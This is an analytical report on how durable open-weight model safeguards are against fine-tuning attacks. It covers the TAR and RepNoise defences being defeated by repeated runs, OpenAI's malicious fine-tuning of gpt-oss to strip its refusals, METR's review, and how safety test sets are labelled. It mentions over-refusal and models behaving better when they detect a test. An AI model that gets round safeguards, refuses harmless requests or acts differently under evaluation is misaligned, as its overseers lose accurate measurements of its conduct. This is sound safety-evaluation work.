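The intermediate measurements show roughly how durability changes with the budget, at least for one kind of attack. The average is less useful, since an attacker needs only one good altered model and can stop training at any time. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during training. The average counts such a recovery in the model's favour, but D(B) doesn't, because the attacker could have kept the earlier version.

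Of the eleven models tested, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, although it had no special defence against tampering. The researchers suggest that its synthetic training text may explain the score, in which case Phi-3 would resemble the ignorant model in the invented table. Size made no consistent difference, since a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights scored higher than versions with 0.6 billion and 4 billion.

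The best of three defended Llama models scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316, a difference too small to show that the defence worked. Each test used only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The undefended model was also a later release, Llama 3.1, while the defended ones were built on Llama 3.

### A claim that went from thousands of steps to hundreds

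The model with the lowest score used a defence called TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning. To apply TAR, the developer first suppresses dangerous knowledge in the model with an existing method. They then repeatedly simulate an attack on a copy, measure how much knowledge the attack recovered, and adjust the original model so that the next attack recovers less. Another part of the training is meant to preserve general ability.

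In the 2024 preprint that Qi and colleagues examined, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR could resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, based on tests with 28 simulated adversaries and attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed only that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". The abstract doesn't explain the change. The smaller claim is closer to the results of independent tests. In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues observed that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent red teams find that the best defences resist several hundred.

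Qi and colleagues tested the model that Tamirisa's team had released. They ran three of the original attacks five times each with the original software, changing only the random seed. The goal was to recover the suppressed biology knowledge, measured with WMDP. In the original paper, two of these attacks had failed, leaving accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing, and the third had reached about 45%.

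The original results fell within the range of the new ones, so there is no reason to doubt that Tamirisa's team reported them accurately. But for each of the three attacks, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the model's accuracy before anyone tried to suppress the knowledge. An attacker whose first run failed could have tried again. The original team sampled too few runs, so the score it found was above the minimum in the formula.

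A second defence, RepNoise, had the same weakness. Its designers' software always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order, some runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

They also found signs that neither defence had removed the behaviour or knowledge it targeted. Training on harmless material that didn't contain the suppressed information largely restored the unwanted behaviour or knowledge, which shouldn't have happened if it had really gone. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than chance on WMDP in the standard test, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in an ordinary chat format and read the whole answer. The later version no longer had this problem, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

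Qi and colleagues also object to using an average as the main result. Twenty of the 28 adversaries in the original biology tests used the same basic approach and the same data with different settings. Only two used the approach that largely defeated TAR. In a hypothetical case, 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and two raise its score to 65%. The average is 28%, which is close to guessing, although anyone who uses one of the two successful attacks recovers most of the knowledge.

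TAR also seems to have made the model much less capable. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended Llama models obtained from other researchers, and only TAR clearly improved the worst harm score, lowering it by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on their general test, compared with 45% for the undefended version. They attribute eight points of that loss to a failure to answer in the requested format and the rest to wrong answers.

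Dahlgren and Muhamed give the TAR model's overall score as 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text, and it ranks last with either figure. Its separate safety score, averaged over the run, was 0.917, which implies that the model got only about 8% of the biology questions right, when guessing would get about 25%. Ignorance alone can't explain accuracy that far below chance. The model was probably often failing to give a recognisable answer, so its high safety score suggests damage more than durable safety.

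Qi and colleagues credit both defences as early progress and accept that such methods may raise an attacker's costs in some cases. If an attack on TAR works only once in five runs, for example, the attacker has to pay for about five runs on average, which may deter an amateur.

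## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss and METR's review of it

Most of the durability studies altered small models that were already public. OpenAI tested a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b (117 billion weights), before releasing it. The test, published in August 2025, tried to produce the most dangerous version of the model that a capable attacker could make. OpenAI calls this process malicious fine-tuning (MFT). It also asked outside experts to criticise its methods.

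### The question and the assumed attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes a capability level called "High". In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions behind the test. The first, about absolute risk, is whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second, about marginal risk, is whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

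The framework also covers AI systems that improve themselves, but OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning in that category. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was too far below the High threshold for some extra training to matter.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong computing infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised material, and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. Such an attacker can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on a finished one. This description fits a well-funded criminal group or a small state programme better than an amateur with a gaming computer.

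The line between adapting a model and building one is less sharp than it sounds. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. This estimate leaves out staff, data and failed attempts, but it suggests that the assumed attacker lacks expertise more than money.

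METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and was one of the outside reviewers, describes a case that the threat model leaves out. A biology start-up might do major retraining for its own purposes and publish the new weights. An attacker could then build on those weights and benefit from retraining that they could not have afforded themselves.

### The altered models and their rivals

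OpenAI made two kinds of altered gpt-oss model. The first refused almost no unsafe requests but was otherwise much the same, and it kept its score on a general science test. OpenAI trained the second kind to be as capable as possible in a dangerous subject, with one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. Comparing the two kinds helps separate skill that the refusals were hiding from skill that the extra training added. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

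OpenAI compared its modified gpt-oss models with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3, which it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what someone could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. For cybersecurity, it used the ordinary o3 because that model refused only 0.7% of the time. It also compared the models with human experts where it could.

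### Results in biology

The released gpt-oss scored 0 on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long written questions about biological threats, because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI modified it, the model beat the expert score of roughly 20%.

The table shows how the version trained for biology did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals | Compared with experts |
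| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | About the same as all three | Better |
| Tacit knowledge (things people learn by doing the work) | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 | Depends on the expert score used |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench (the same skill, with unpublished procedures) | Worse | Clearly better | Worse |

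The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. In the model card, which reports results for the release version of gpt-oss instead of a near-final one, o3 comes first on that test too. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this.

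SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered versions did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also did manual red teaming and longer tasks, and OpenAI reports that over the whole assessment the altered model remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Most of the evidence therefore places the altered model below o3, though the gap was small in places.

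### Results in cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI puts the altered model 3 percentage points behind o3. OpenAI didn't report the altered model's scores on the easier puzzles because it had used them for training. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

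The released model had never refused the cyber tests, so removing its refusals could not reveal any hidden skill. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches, and training on more puzzles didn't fix this. Wallace and colleagues also tried three other ways to raise the model's score, but none added more than four percentage points.

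Repeated attempts might help an attacker more. The researchers estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles at least once if it had 367 attempts at each. They think needing that many attempts would deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer doesn't have to avoid detection, so the low scores are less reassuring about that use.

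### Rivals that nobody fine-tuned

OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and, in most tests, a web browser. It tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 largely as their developers had released them, but used jailbreaks to get past their refusals on the Gryphon questions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this approach underestimates the worst the rival models could do.

Comparing a modified gpt-oss with an unmodified rival probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss. An estimate of marginal risk should use modified versions of both models. Attackers can keep a rival's original version if training doesn't improve it, so the best version available to them is at least as capable as the released one. For example, if fine-tuning would have raised DeepSeek R1's score by five points, a four-point lead for gpt-oss would have disappeared.

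This reasoning assumes that OpenAI brought out nearly all of gpt-oss's capability. If a better attacker could add ten points to gpt-oss's score but only five to the rival's, the true lead would be nine points, not four. OpenAI put great effort into its own model and none into retraining the others, so it probably underestimated gpt-oss by less than it underestimated the others, but nobody has measured either error.

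OpenAI made two partial attempts to make the comparison fairer. It included Perplexity's Deep Research, a hosted product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with browsing, as a rough guide to what better tools could add to an open model. It also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the released rivals, and on most biology tests at least one rival came close to it or beat it. This second comparison was fair, but it used the released models when the relevant versions were the modified ones.

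If the rivals would also have improved with training, the open models people could already download in 2025 were more dangerous than OpenAI's scores suggest, so the unequal treatment is no reason for reassurance about absolute risk.

### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They didn't repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that malicious fine-tuning on this scale takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have, so outsiders would probably have learned little about the worst case by trying it themselves.

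This is a reasonable argument for a review but a weaker one against independent tests. A team with a smaller budget can't establish the worst case, but it can disprove a reassuring claim if its attack gets further than the developer's did. The durability studies disproved claims about several published defences this way.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. OpenAI would consider only recommendations about catastrophic risk that would improve the attempts to draw out dangerous capabilities or add evaluations. They also had to be achievable within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

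The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training material and transcripts of tests. The results in these materials came from an altered version of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments only after receiving the reviewers' recommendations. This gave the reviewers a chance to change the experiments, but they couldn't check the gpt-oss results at that stage. METR later followed up by reading the published paper.

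METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. It considers five of the six implemented:

- OpenAI rechecked its ProtocolQA results. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.
- OpenAI improved the training of its biology version to suit that test better.
- It published how scores changed when the model had more computing time to answer.
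- It stated what expertise, money and data the attacker was assumed to have.
- It gave results for a version that had only lost its refusals, so that readers could tell refusal from inability.

The sixth was to give clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR considers it only partly addressed.

METR writes that, according to OpenAI's model card, OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The card gives only a combined count for all the reviewers, with 11 of 22 recommendations adopted, including nine of the 12 that they had marked urgent. METR may have taken its figure from the nine urgent ones, or the difference may be the item on criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as zero. Either way, OpenAI acted on most of what METR considered urgent and on only three of its 11 other recommendations.

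### The unpublished thresholds

Whether gpt-oss stayed below High depends on the threshold for High. METR asked OpenAI to publish its criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, using test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

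These two replies are compatible, since a company can set thresholds in advance and still weigh other evidence. But outsiders can't check a prediction they haven't seen. Registering a threshold is useful because it prevents the tester from changing it after seeing the score, and readers have only OpenAI's word that it didn't do this.

Whether gpt-oss is above expert level on the tacit-knowledge test depends on which expert score it is compared with. OpenAI reports that every model scored higher than the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none scored higher than the experts' consensus answer (80%). For ProtocolQA, the model card describes 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile.

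OpenAI had rated o3 below High even though o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR inferred that ProtocolQA was especially important to the rating. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused because the test measured something that its other tests did not.

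OpenAI also had METR remove a mention of differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The mention was in METR's discussion of OpenAI's response on the criteria. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions.

The removed passage, which readers know about only because METR disclosed it, concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thinks OpenAI hadn't fully carried out. Companies often keep drafts confidential, and a change between drafts may be an innocent correction, but readers can't find out whether the draft was more specific about the criteria.

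In November 2025 OpenAI published sample terms from its agreements with outside assessors. The terms require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treat the assessors' own work as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published terms do not limit its approval to those grounds. It offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

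METR suggests that a developer should ideally publish fixed thresholds. As a compromise, the developer could update them regularly and show them to outside reviewers before each evaluation. That would be a small burden for OpenAI, and it wouldn't reveal how to alter a model.

### Does the evidence support the release?

OpenAI argues, roughly, that releasing the gpt-oss weights adds little risk. It treats its altered models as a good estimate of what a strong attacker could make from gpt-oss. Those models scored below o3, which is below High, so OpenAI concludes that altered gpt-oss is below High too. It adds that other open models already come close to altered gpt-oss.

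OpenAI's estimate of what an attacker could do was strong for 2025, because it used its best in-house training methods, which few attackers could match at the time. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training material was limited and their tools simple, and that they might have fallen short of the model's maximum capability. Released weights also can't be recalled, so attackers can modify them later with methods that OpenAI didn't have. And since the researchers simulated only one attacker, a well-funded one, they can't say how much an amateur would need to spend to reach most of the same capability.

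The comparison with o3 is good evidence for cybersecurity, where every version of gpt-oss scored lower than o3 and all the models failed the hardest tasks. The biology results are closer. The tests are also proxies for real work, and some are small. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, so a model that scored 30% could plausibly have a true rate above the 36.4% that OpenAI uses to represent expert performance.

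The claim that o3 is below High is the hardest for an outsider to assess. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that altered gpt-oss did not reach High. The group may well be right, and nothing in METR's review contradicts it. But METR wasn't asked whether the thresholds were valid, and OpenAI did not show it what they were. An outsider can confirm that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but has to trust OpenAI's judgement that it was too weak to reach High.

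The marginal-risk claim has better support, since the unequal treatment of rivals probably makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But the claim depended on which rivals were available. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, which the altered versions beat. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the process, and OpenAI then found that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced what open models could do. Two other companies' releases had made gpt-oss look safer, which is the "boiling frog" problem. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also consider absolute risk.

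Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could help more attackers than a larger model with the same scores. The researchers note that they didn't measure ease of use.

The evidence supports the claim that releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 added little to the biological and cyber capabilities people could already get from open models. It gives weaker support to the claim that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, because readers can't see that threshold. It can't settle whether the release was right, which also depends on the benefits and on how much risk is acceptable, and Wallace and colleagues don't claim to decide that. In the original abstract, they wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, they instead conclude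 that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, which is closer to what they measured.

### Who published such a test in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, another American company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case capabilities, in addition to running its ordinary evaluations. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

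Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants" that the company used to estimate what the model could do in those same subjects without its safeguards. The card gives no scores for these variants, only the conclusion that Inkling doesn't materially add to what existing open-weight models offer. This is plausible, since Inkling trails the open model GLM-5.2 on most of the general tests in the card, but a model can be mediocre in general and still be good at something dangerous. Unlike OpenAI's published results, the card doesn't give readers enough information to dispute its conclusion.

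Thinking Machines Lab looked further than OpenAI in one respect. It says that matching existing models is not enough, and that it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ability to handle images and sound, or ease of customisation might make harmful skills easier to use. Inkling has 975 billion weights, and even its compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, so fewer people can run it at home than can run gpt-oss.

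Meta reported no such test for Code World Model, its open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code, which has 32 billion weights. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) says the assessment left out malicious fine-tuning, on the assumption that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models. Meta plans to explore such fine-tuning in future evaluations.

That assumption is hard to defend for an open-weight model, because a malicious user without the expertise can download a copy that somebody else has altered. Meta also noticed that the models it tested sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, and thought safety training might be the reason. If so, some of its scores reflect a tendency not to attempt the challenges, which an altered copy might not have.

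Meta's conclusion may still be right. Code World Model did about as well as, or worse than, three other open models, all from 2025. For example, it solved 10 of 40 public hacking challenges, while gpt-oss-120b solved 11. It is therefore unlikely to have been ahead of the open models available in May 2026. But Meta did not modify any of the four models, so its results compare them only as released.

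Meta's later Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is a less clear case. The copy of its card hosted by NVIDIA lists chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks under preparedness, but readers can't tell from a rating in these categories whether Meta changed the weights before testing.

| Model | Did the developer report testing an altered version? | What it published about the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
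| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity | Scores, comparisons and limitations |
| Code World Model (report of May 2026) | No | The reason for leaving it out and a plan to do it later |
| Inkling (July 2026) | Yes, for weapons and cybersecurity | A conclusion, with no scores for the altered versions in the model card |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Unclear | Preparedness ratings that don't settle the question |

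A developer may also run a modification test and keep it private, so a card that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that no test was run. Meta's explicit statement is more useful to a regulator than a rating alone, because it identifies which test is missing.

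## How evaluation sets are labelled

An evaluation set is a file of test questions, and its labels are notes on those questions. Testers need labels for every question they use. OpenAI, for example, knew which hacking puzzles it had used to train its altered gpt-oss, so it could leave them out of the results. Seven labels matter most in a modification test.

| Label | What it records | Error it prevents |
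| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard type and severity | The kind of harm and how serious it could be | Counting an insult and help with a weapon as equal failures |
| Expected behaviour | Whether the model should refuse, answer or answer in part | Rewarding a model that refuses harmless questions |
| Role | Whether testers use the question for training, for validation or only for the final test | Mistaking memory for skill |
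| Access level | Whether the question is public, available on request or withheld | Trusting a score on questions the developer could practise on |
| Version | Which edition of the set the tester used | Comparing scores from different questions |
| Canary string | A unique marker in the file | Overlooking that the file has got into training data |
| Grader's verdict | Refusal, inability, wrong answer or harmful answer | Mistaking ignorance for good behaviour |

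The grader adds the verdict after the model has replied. The other labels should be in place before the test starts.

### Hazard type and severity

MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks, sorts the requests in its AILuminate test into 12 hazard categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides these into three groups. Physical hazards, such as violent crime, could get somebody hurt. Nonphysical hazards include defamation and fraud. Contextual hazards, such as sexual content, are a problem only in some products, so a tester can leave them out for the others.

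AILuminate assigns a category to each question rather than to the reply, so if a question filed under defamation leads a model to help with a fraud, the failure counts under defamation. A poor grade in one category therefore doesn't always mean that the model produces that kind of harm.

AILuminate has no label for severity. Its graders mark each reply only as violating the rules or not, and Ghosh and colleagues list a graded scale as a possible improvement. The 440 requests that Fraser and colleagues used also count equally towards one harm score, though they range from terrorism to unqualified medical advice. Two altered models that each gave harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests would both score 0.20, even if one gave careless financial advice and the other gave usable help with weapons.

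### Refuse, answer or answer in part

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a set of harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2023 to expose such models. It has 250 harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program that has frozen, and 200 similarly worded requests that a model should refuse. A tester who uses both groups can tell whether a defence has made a model safer or only more likely to refuse harmless requests.

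For some requests, the right response lies between refusal and full help. Under AILuminate's rules, a model may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. It may give medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it adds a disclaimer, and graders check for the disclaimer but not whether the advice is true. For child sexual exploitation, even a description of the abuse is unacceptable.

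People can also attach the wrong expected behaviour to a set. Fraser and colleagues list WMDP, the multiple-choice test that many durability studies use, as a "refusal benchmark", which they define as a set of harmful questions that a safe model must refuse. But WMDP measures knowledge, and the usual scoring gives the model no opportunity to refuse. Someone who treated WMDP as a refusal test would wrongly count every correct answer as a failure of refusal training.

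### Proxy questions and the ones left out

WMDP is a proxy test set. Its questions are meant to be safe to publish, but a model that does well on them probably also knows more dangerous things. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of hazard, from ordinary textbook knowledge to information that would directly help someone make a weapon. WMDP's 3,668 questions come from the middle level. They cover prerequisites for the dangerous material, components of it, and knowledge closely related to it.

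The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and kept them as a private set. They used this set to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge. If they are, a model should do about equally well on both sets. The model they tested, Zephyr-7B, did so both before and after they tried to remove its hazardous knowledge.

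That supports the proxy, but only for one small model. With 122 questions, the private score also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which could hide a modest difference.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A high score for a modified model is therefore a reason to run harder tests, while a low score is more reassuring, provided the modification hasn't damaged the model.

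WMDP was still in use in 2026, when Dahlgren and Muhamed based their safety score on its biology questions.

### Training, validation and held-out sets

Testers use training questions to change the model and validation questions to make choices such as when to stop training. They keep held-out questions out of both steps so that they can use them to measure the result.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss used evaluation sets in all three roles. For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on private material and several public sets, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 easier or ungraded hacking challenges. They used Cybench, a public set of such challenges, to decide when to stop training, after removing the few that overlapped with their other sets. They held out the professional-level challenges for the final test.

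Once a model has been trained on an evaluation set, its score on that set no longer measures its knowledge of the field, because it can answer from memory. For example, a model might answer 40% of questions in a field correctly. If it is then trained on 500 published questions, it might answer 90% of those correctly but only 45% of new ones. A report based on the published set would show a gain of 50 percentage points, although the model improved by only five points on new questions.

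OpenAI trained its biology version on the WMDP questions, so a WMDP score could not measure how much the model gained. OpenAI was still right to train on them, because an attacker could download the same questions. Testing a model on its training questions can also make a defence look good. A developer who trains a model to refuse the exact requests in a public test will get an excellent refusal score that may not carry over to other requests.

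Using questions for validation inflates scores less than training on them does. The model never learns the answers to the validation questions, but the tester chooses the version that does best on them, and the best of many scores is usually high partly by luck. Scores on the professional challenges did not have this problem because OpenAI did not use the challenges to train the model or to decide when to stop training.

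Held-out questions also need protection during the test. The altered gpt-oss could browse the web, where people post solutions to old hacking competitions. OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions, along with most pages that named a challenge or gave its answer, and saw no cheating through the browser. For TroubleshootingBench, one of the biology tests, it asked experts to write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online.

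The other biology tests were less independent of the training. OpenAI trained on another part of the collection that ProtocolQA belongs to. Gryphon Scientific, which helped write two of the tests, had also helped create some of the training material. Even if no test question appeared in the training material, the model may have become used to the style. This could have given it a small advantage over the rival models, which had no such training.

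### Public, on request or withheld

AILuminate has two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard category. Developers use the practice set to find faults in their own systems. MLCommons publishes 10% of it and provides the rest on request. The official set determines the grades, and MLCommons keeps it confidential so that developers can't tune their models to it.

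MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the old ones, deliberately or not.

Questions are hard to keep from the developer of a hosted model, because every prompt passes through the developer's servers. Open-weight models are easier to test well in this respect, because a tester who has downloaded the weights can run withheld prompts on a private machine.

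HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) is a public set of harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks and defences. It has separate validation and test portions, so a team can tune its method on the validation portion and report results on the test portion. But nothing prevents a developer from training on both. HarmBench and XSTest have been public for years, so anyone who tests a 2026 model with them should allow for the chance that the model has already learned some of the prompts.

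### Why the version matters

AILuminate grades most models against a reference based on the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A model is Good if the share of its replies that violate the rules is 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate, and Poor if it is at least three times that rate. A model that violates the rules in 3% of its replies is therefore Good when the reference rate is 3%. If better small models later lower the reference rate to 1%, the same model becomes Poor even though it hasn't changed.

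Ghosh and colleagues require anyone who publishes a result to give the benchmark's version number and to declare results from retired versions obsolete. They also require the advertised system to have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. An altered copy of a highly graded model therefore counts as untested.

In mid-2026 MLCommons offered AILuminate in English and French and was still developing Chinese and Hindi versions. Its jailbreak benchmark, which adds attacks to the ordinary prompts, was a draft, version 0.5. MLCommons had tested 39 systems with it, and none did better with the attacks than on the ordinary prompts. The draft's results are labelled "0.5 en us official ensemble", which gives the version, language, country, prompt set and apparently the type of grader.

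### Canary strings

BIG-bench, a large public collection of language-model tests from 2022, popularised canary strings. Its files contain a long random identifier and a notice that the contents should not go into training data. A developer can search its training text for the identifier and discard any file that contains it.

Outsiders can use the identifier to check for a leak by comparing the probability a model gives the true string with the probabilities it gives random strings of the same form. If the true string is far more probable, the model has almost certainly been trained on it. The test is easiest with open-weight models, because the tester can read the probabilities directly.

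A positive test for a canary string shows only that the string was in the training data. It may have come from a web page about canaries that contained none of the test questions. A negative result is even weaker evidence, since someone may have copied the questions without the string. The string helps honest developers avoid training on the file by mistake, but a dishonest developer who wants to train on it will ignore the notice.

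Ghosh and colleagues appear to mark canaries, in a list of precautions, as one that AILuminate 1.0 had not adopted. Canaries would be more useful in the public prompts, which MLCommons released under a licence that allows copying and reuse, than in the confidential set, as long as that set stays confidential.

### The grader's verdict

Without a verdict, a reader could think the released gpt-oss scored 0 on a biology test because it didn't know the answers, when it had refused to give them. MLCommons found a related problem when it piloted a test that combined images with questions. Some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the question, and Ghosh and colleagues call such models "safe by accident". Further training could make them dangerous by improving their understanding, without removing any refusals.

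StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that Souly and colleagues published with a grader in 2024, addresses the opposite mistake of counting every reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. Its grader scores a refusal as zero and any other reply by how specific and convincing it is. Hossain and colleagues graded answers on the same criteria in 2026. HarmBench's grader only checks whether the reply carries out the request.

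A grader that doesn't know the subject may not notice that a convincing answer is wrong. To tell wrong answers from harmful ones, testers need an answer key or an expert. Expertise also matters outside the sciences. MLCommons brought in a Stanford psychiatry group to assess replies about suicide and self-harm, because ordinary annotators may not recognise unacceptable replies.

AILuminate's grader combines several language models. MLCommons trained some of them on replies that three people had labelled by majority vote. It designed the grader to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so the grader wrongly marks many safe replies as harmful. Because the same grader scores the reference models, this error partly cancels out when AILuminate compares other models with them. The error would also partly cancel out when comparing one model before and after modification, unless the modification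 changed the style of the replies in a way that affected how often the grader was wrong.

MLCommons keeps the grader's details secret. A developer with a copy of the grader could use it to screen its model's replies and get a perfect score without making the model safer.

| Set | Contents | Expected behaviour | Access | What the grader records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP | 3,668 multiple-choice proxy questions | Answer, since it tests knowledge | Public, with 122 further biology questions withheld | Right or wrong |
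| HarmBench | Harmful requests | Refuse | Public | Whether the reply carries out the request |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | Refuse | Public | Refusal, or how specific and convincing the reply is |
| XSTest | 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests | Answer the harmless ones and refuse the rest | Public | Compliance, partial refusal or full refusal |
| AILuminate | 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories | Depends on the category | 1,200 public, the rest of the practice set on request, the official set withheld | Violating or not |

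### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a tester gives an altered model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and a language model grades the replies. All the figures are invented.

| Verdict | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 60 | 15 |
| Tried but could not answer | 8 | 3 |
| Gave a wrong answer | 12 | 6 |
| Gave a correct, useful answer | 20 | 76 |

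Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer. If a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests usefully, tries and fails to answer another 20, and refuses the rest, its harmful compliance is 20%. A tester who counted every reply that wasn't a refusal would report 40%. That figure measures how often the model tries to comply, which is also worth knowing because the 20 failed attempts might succeed after better training.

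Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refused, here 15 of 100, or 15%. Without labels for expected behaviour, the tester could only report that the model refused 75 of 200 requests, or 37.5%. A model that refused 75 harmless requests and no harmful ones would get the same figure.

A person then grades the same 200 replies and disagrees with the language model on 18 of them (9%). Fourteen of these disagreements concern harmful requests. In eight of the 14, the person judged the reply a useful harmful answer where the language model had recorded a wrong one, and in two the reverse was true. The other four don't affect the count of useful answers. By the person's count, harmful compliance is therefore 20 + 8 − 2, or 26%, compared with 20% by the language model's count.

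On whether a harmful request got a useful answer, the two graders agree in 90 cases out of 100. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both say "no" most of the time. Someone who knew only how often each grader says "yes" would expect them to agree in 0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.74 of cases, or 64.4%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, takes this into account:

**(0.90 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.72**

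This is slightly below the 0.81 reported for the grader Fraser and colleagues used. With agreement at this level, a difference of five or six points between two models is weak evidence that the models really differ.

### Could the labels give the test away?

If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with a real user. Attaching a label such as "hazard: weapons, expected behaviour: refuse" to a prompt would make the test easy to detect. To avoid this, the tester keeps the labels in a separate file, sends the model only the request, and then matches replies to labels by number. The canary string should also stay in the file and out of the prompts.

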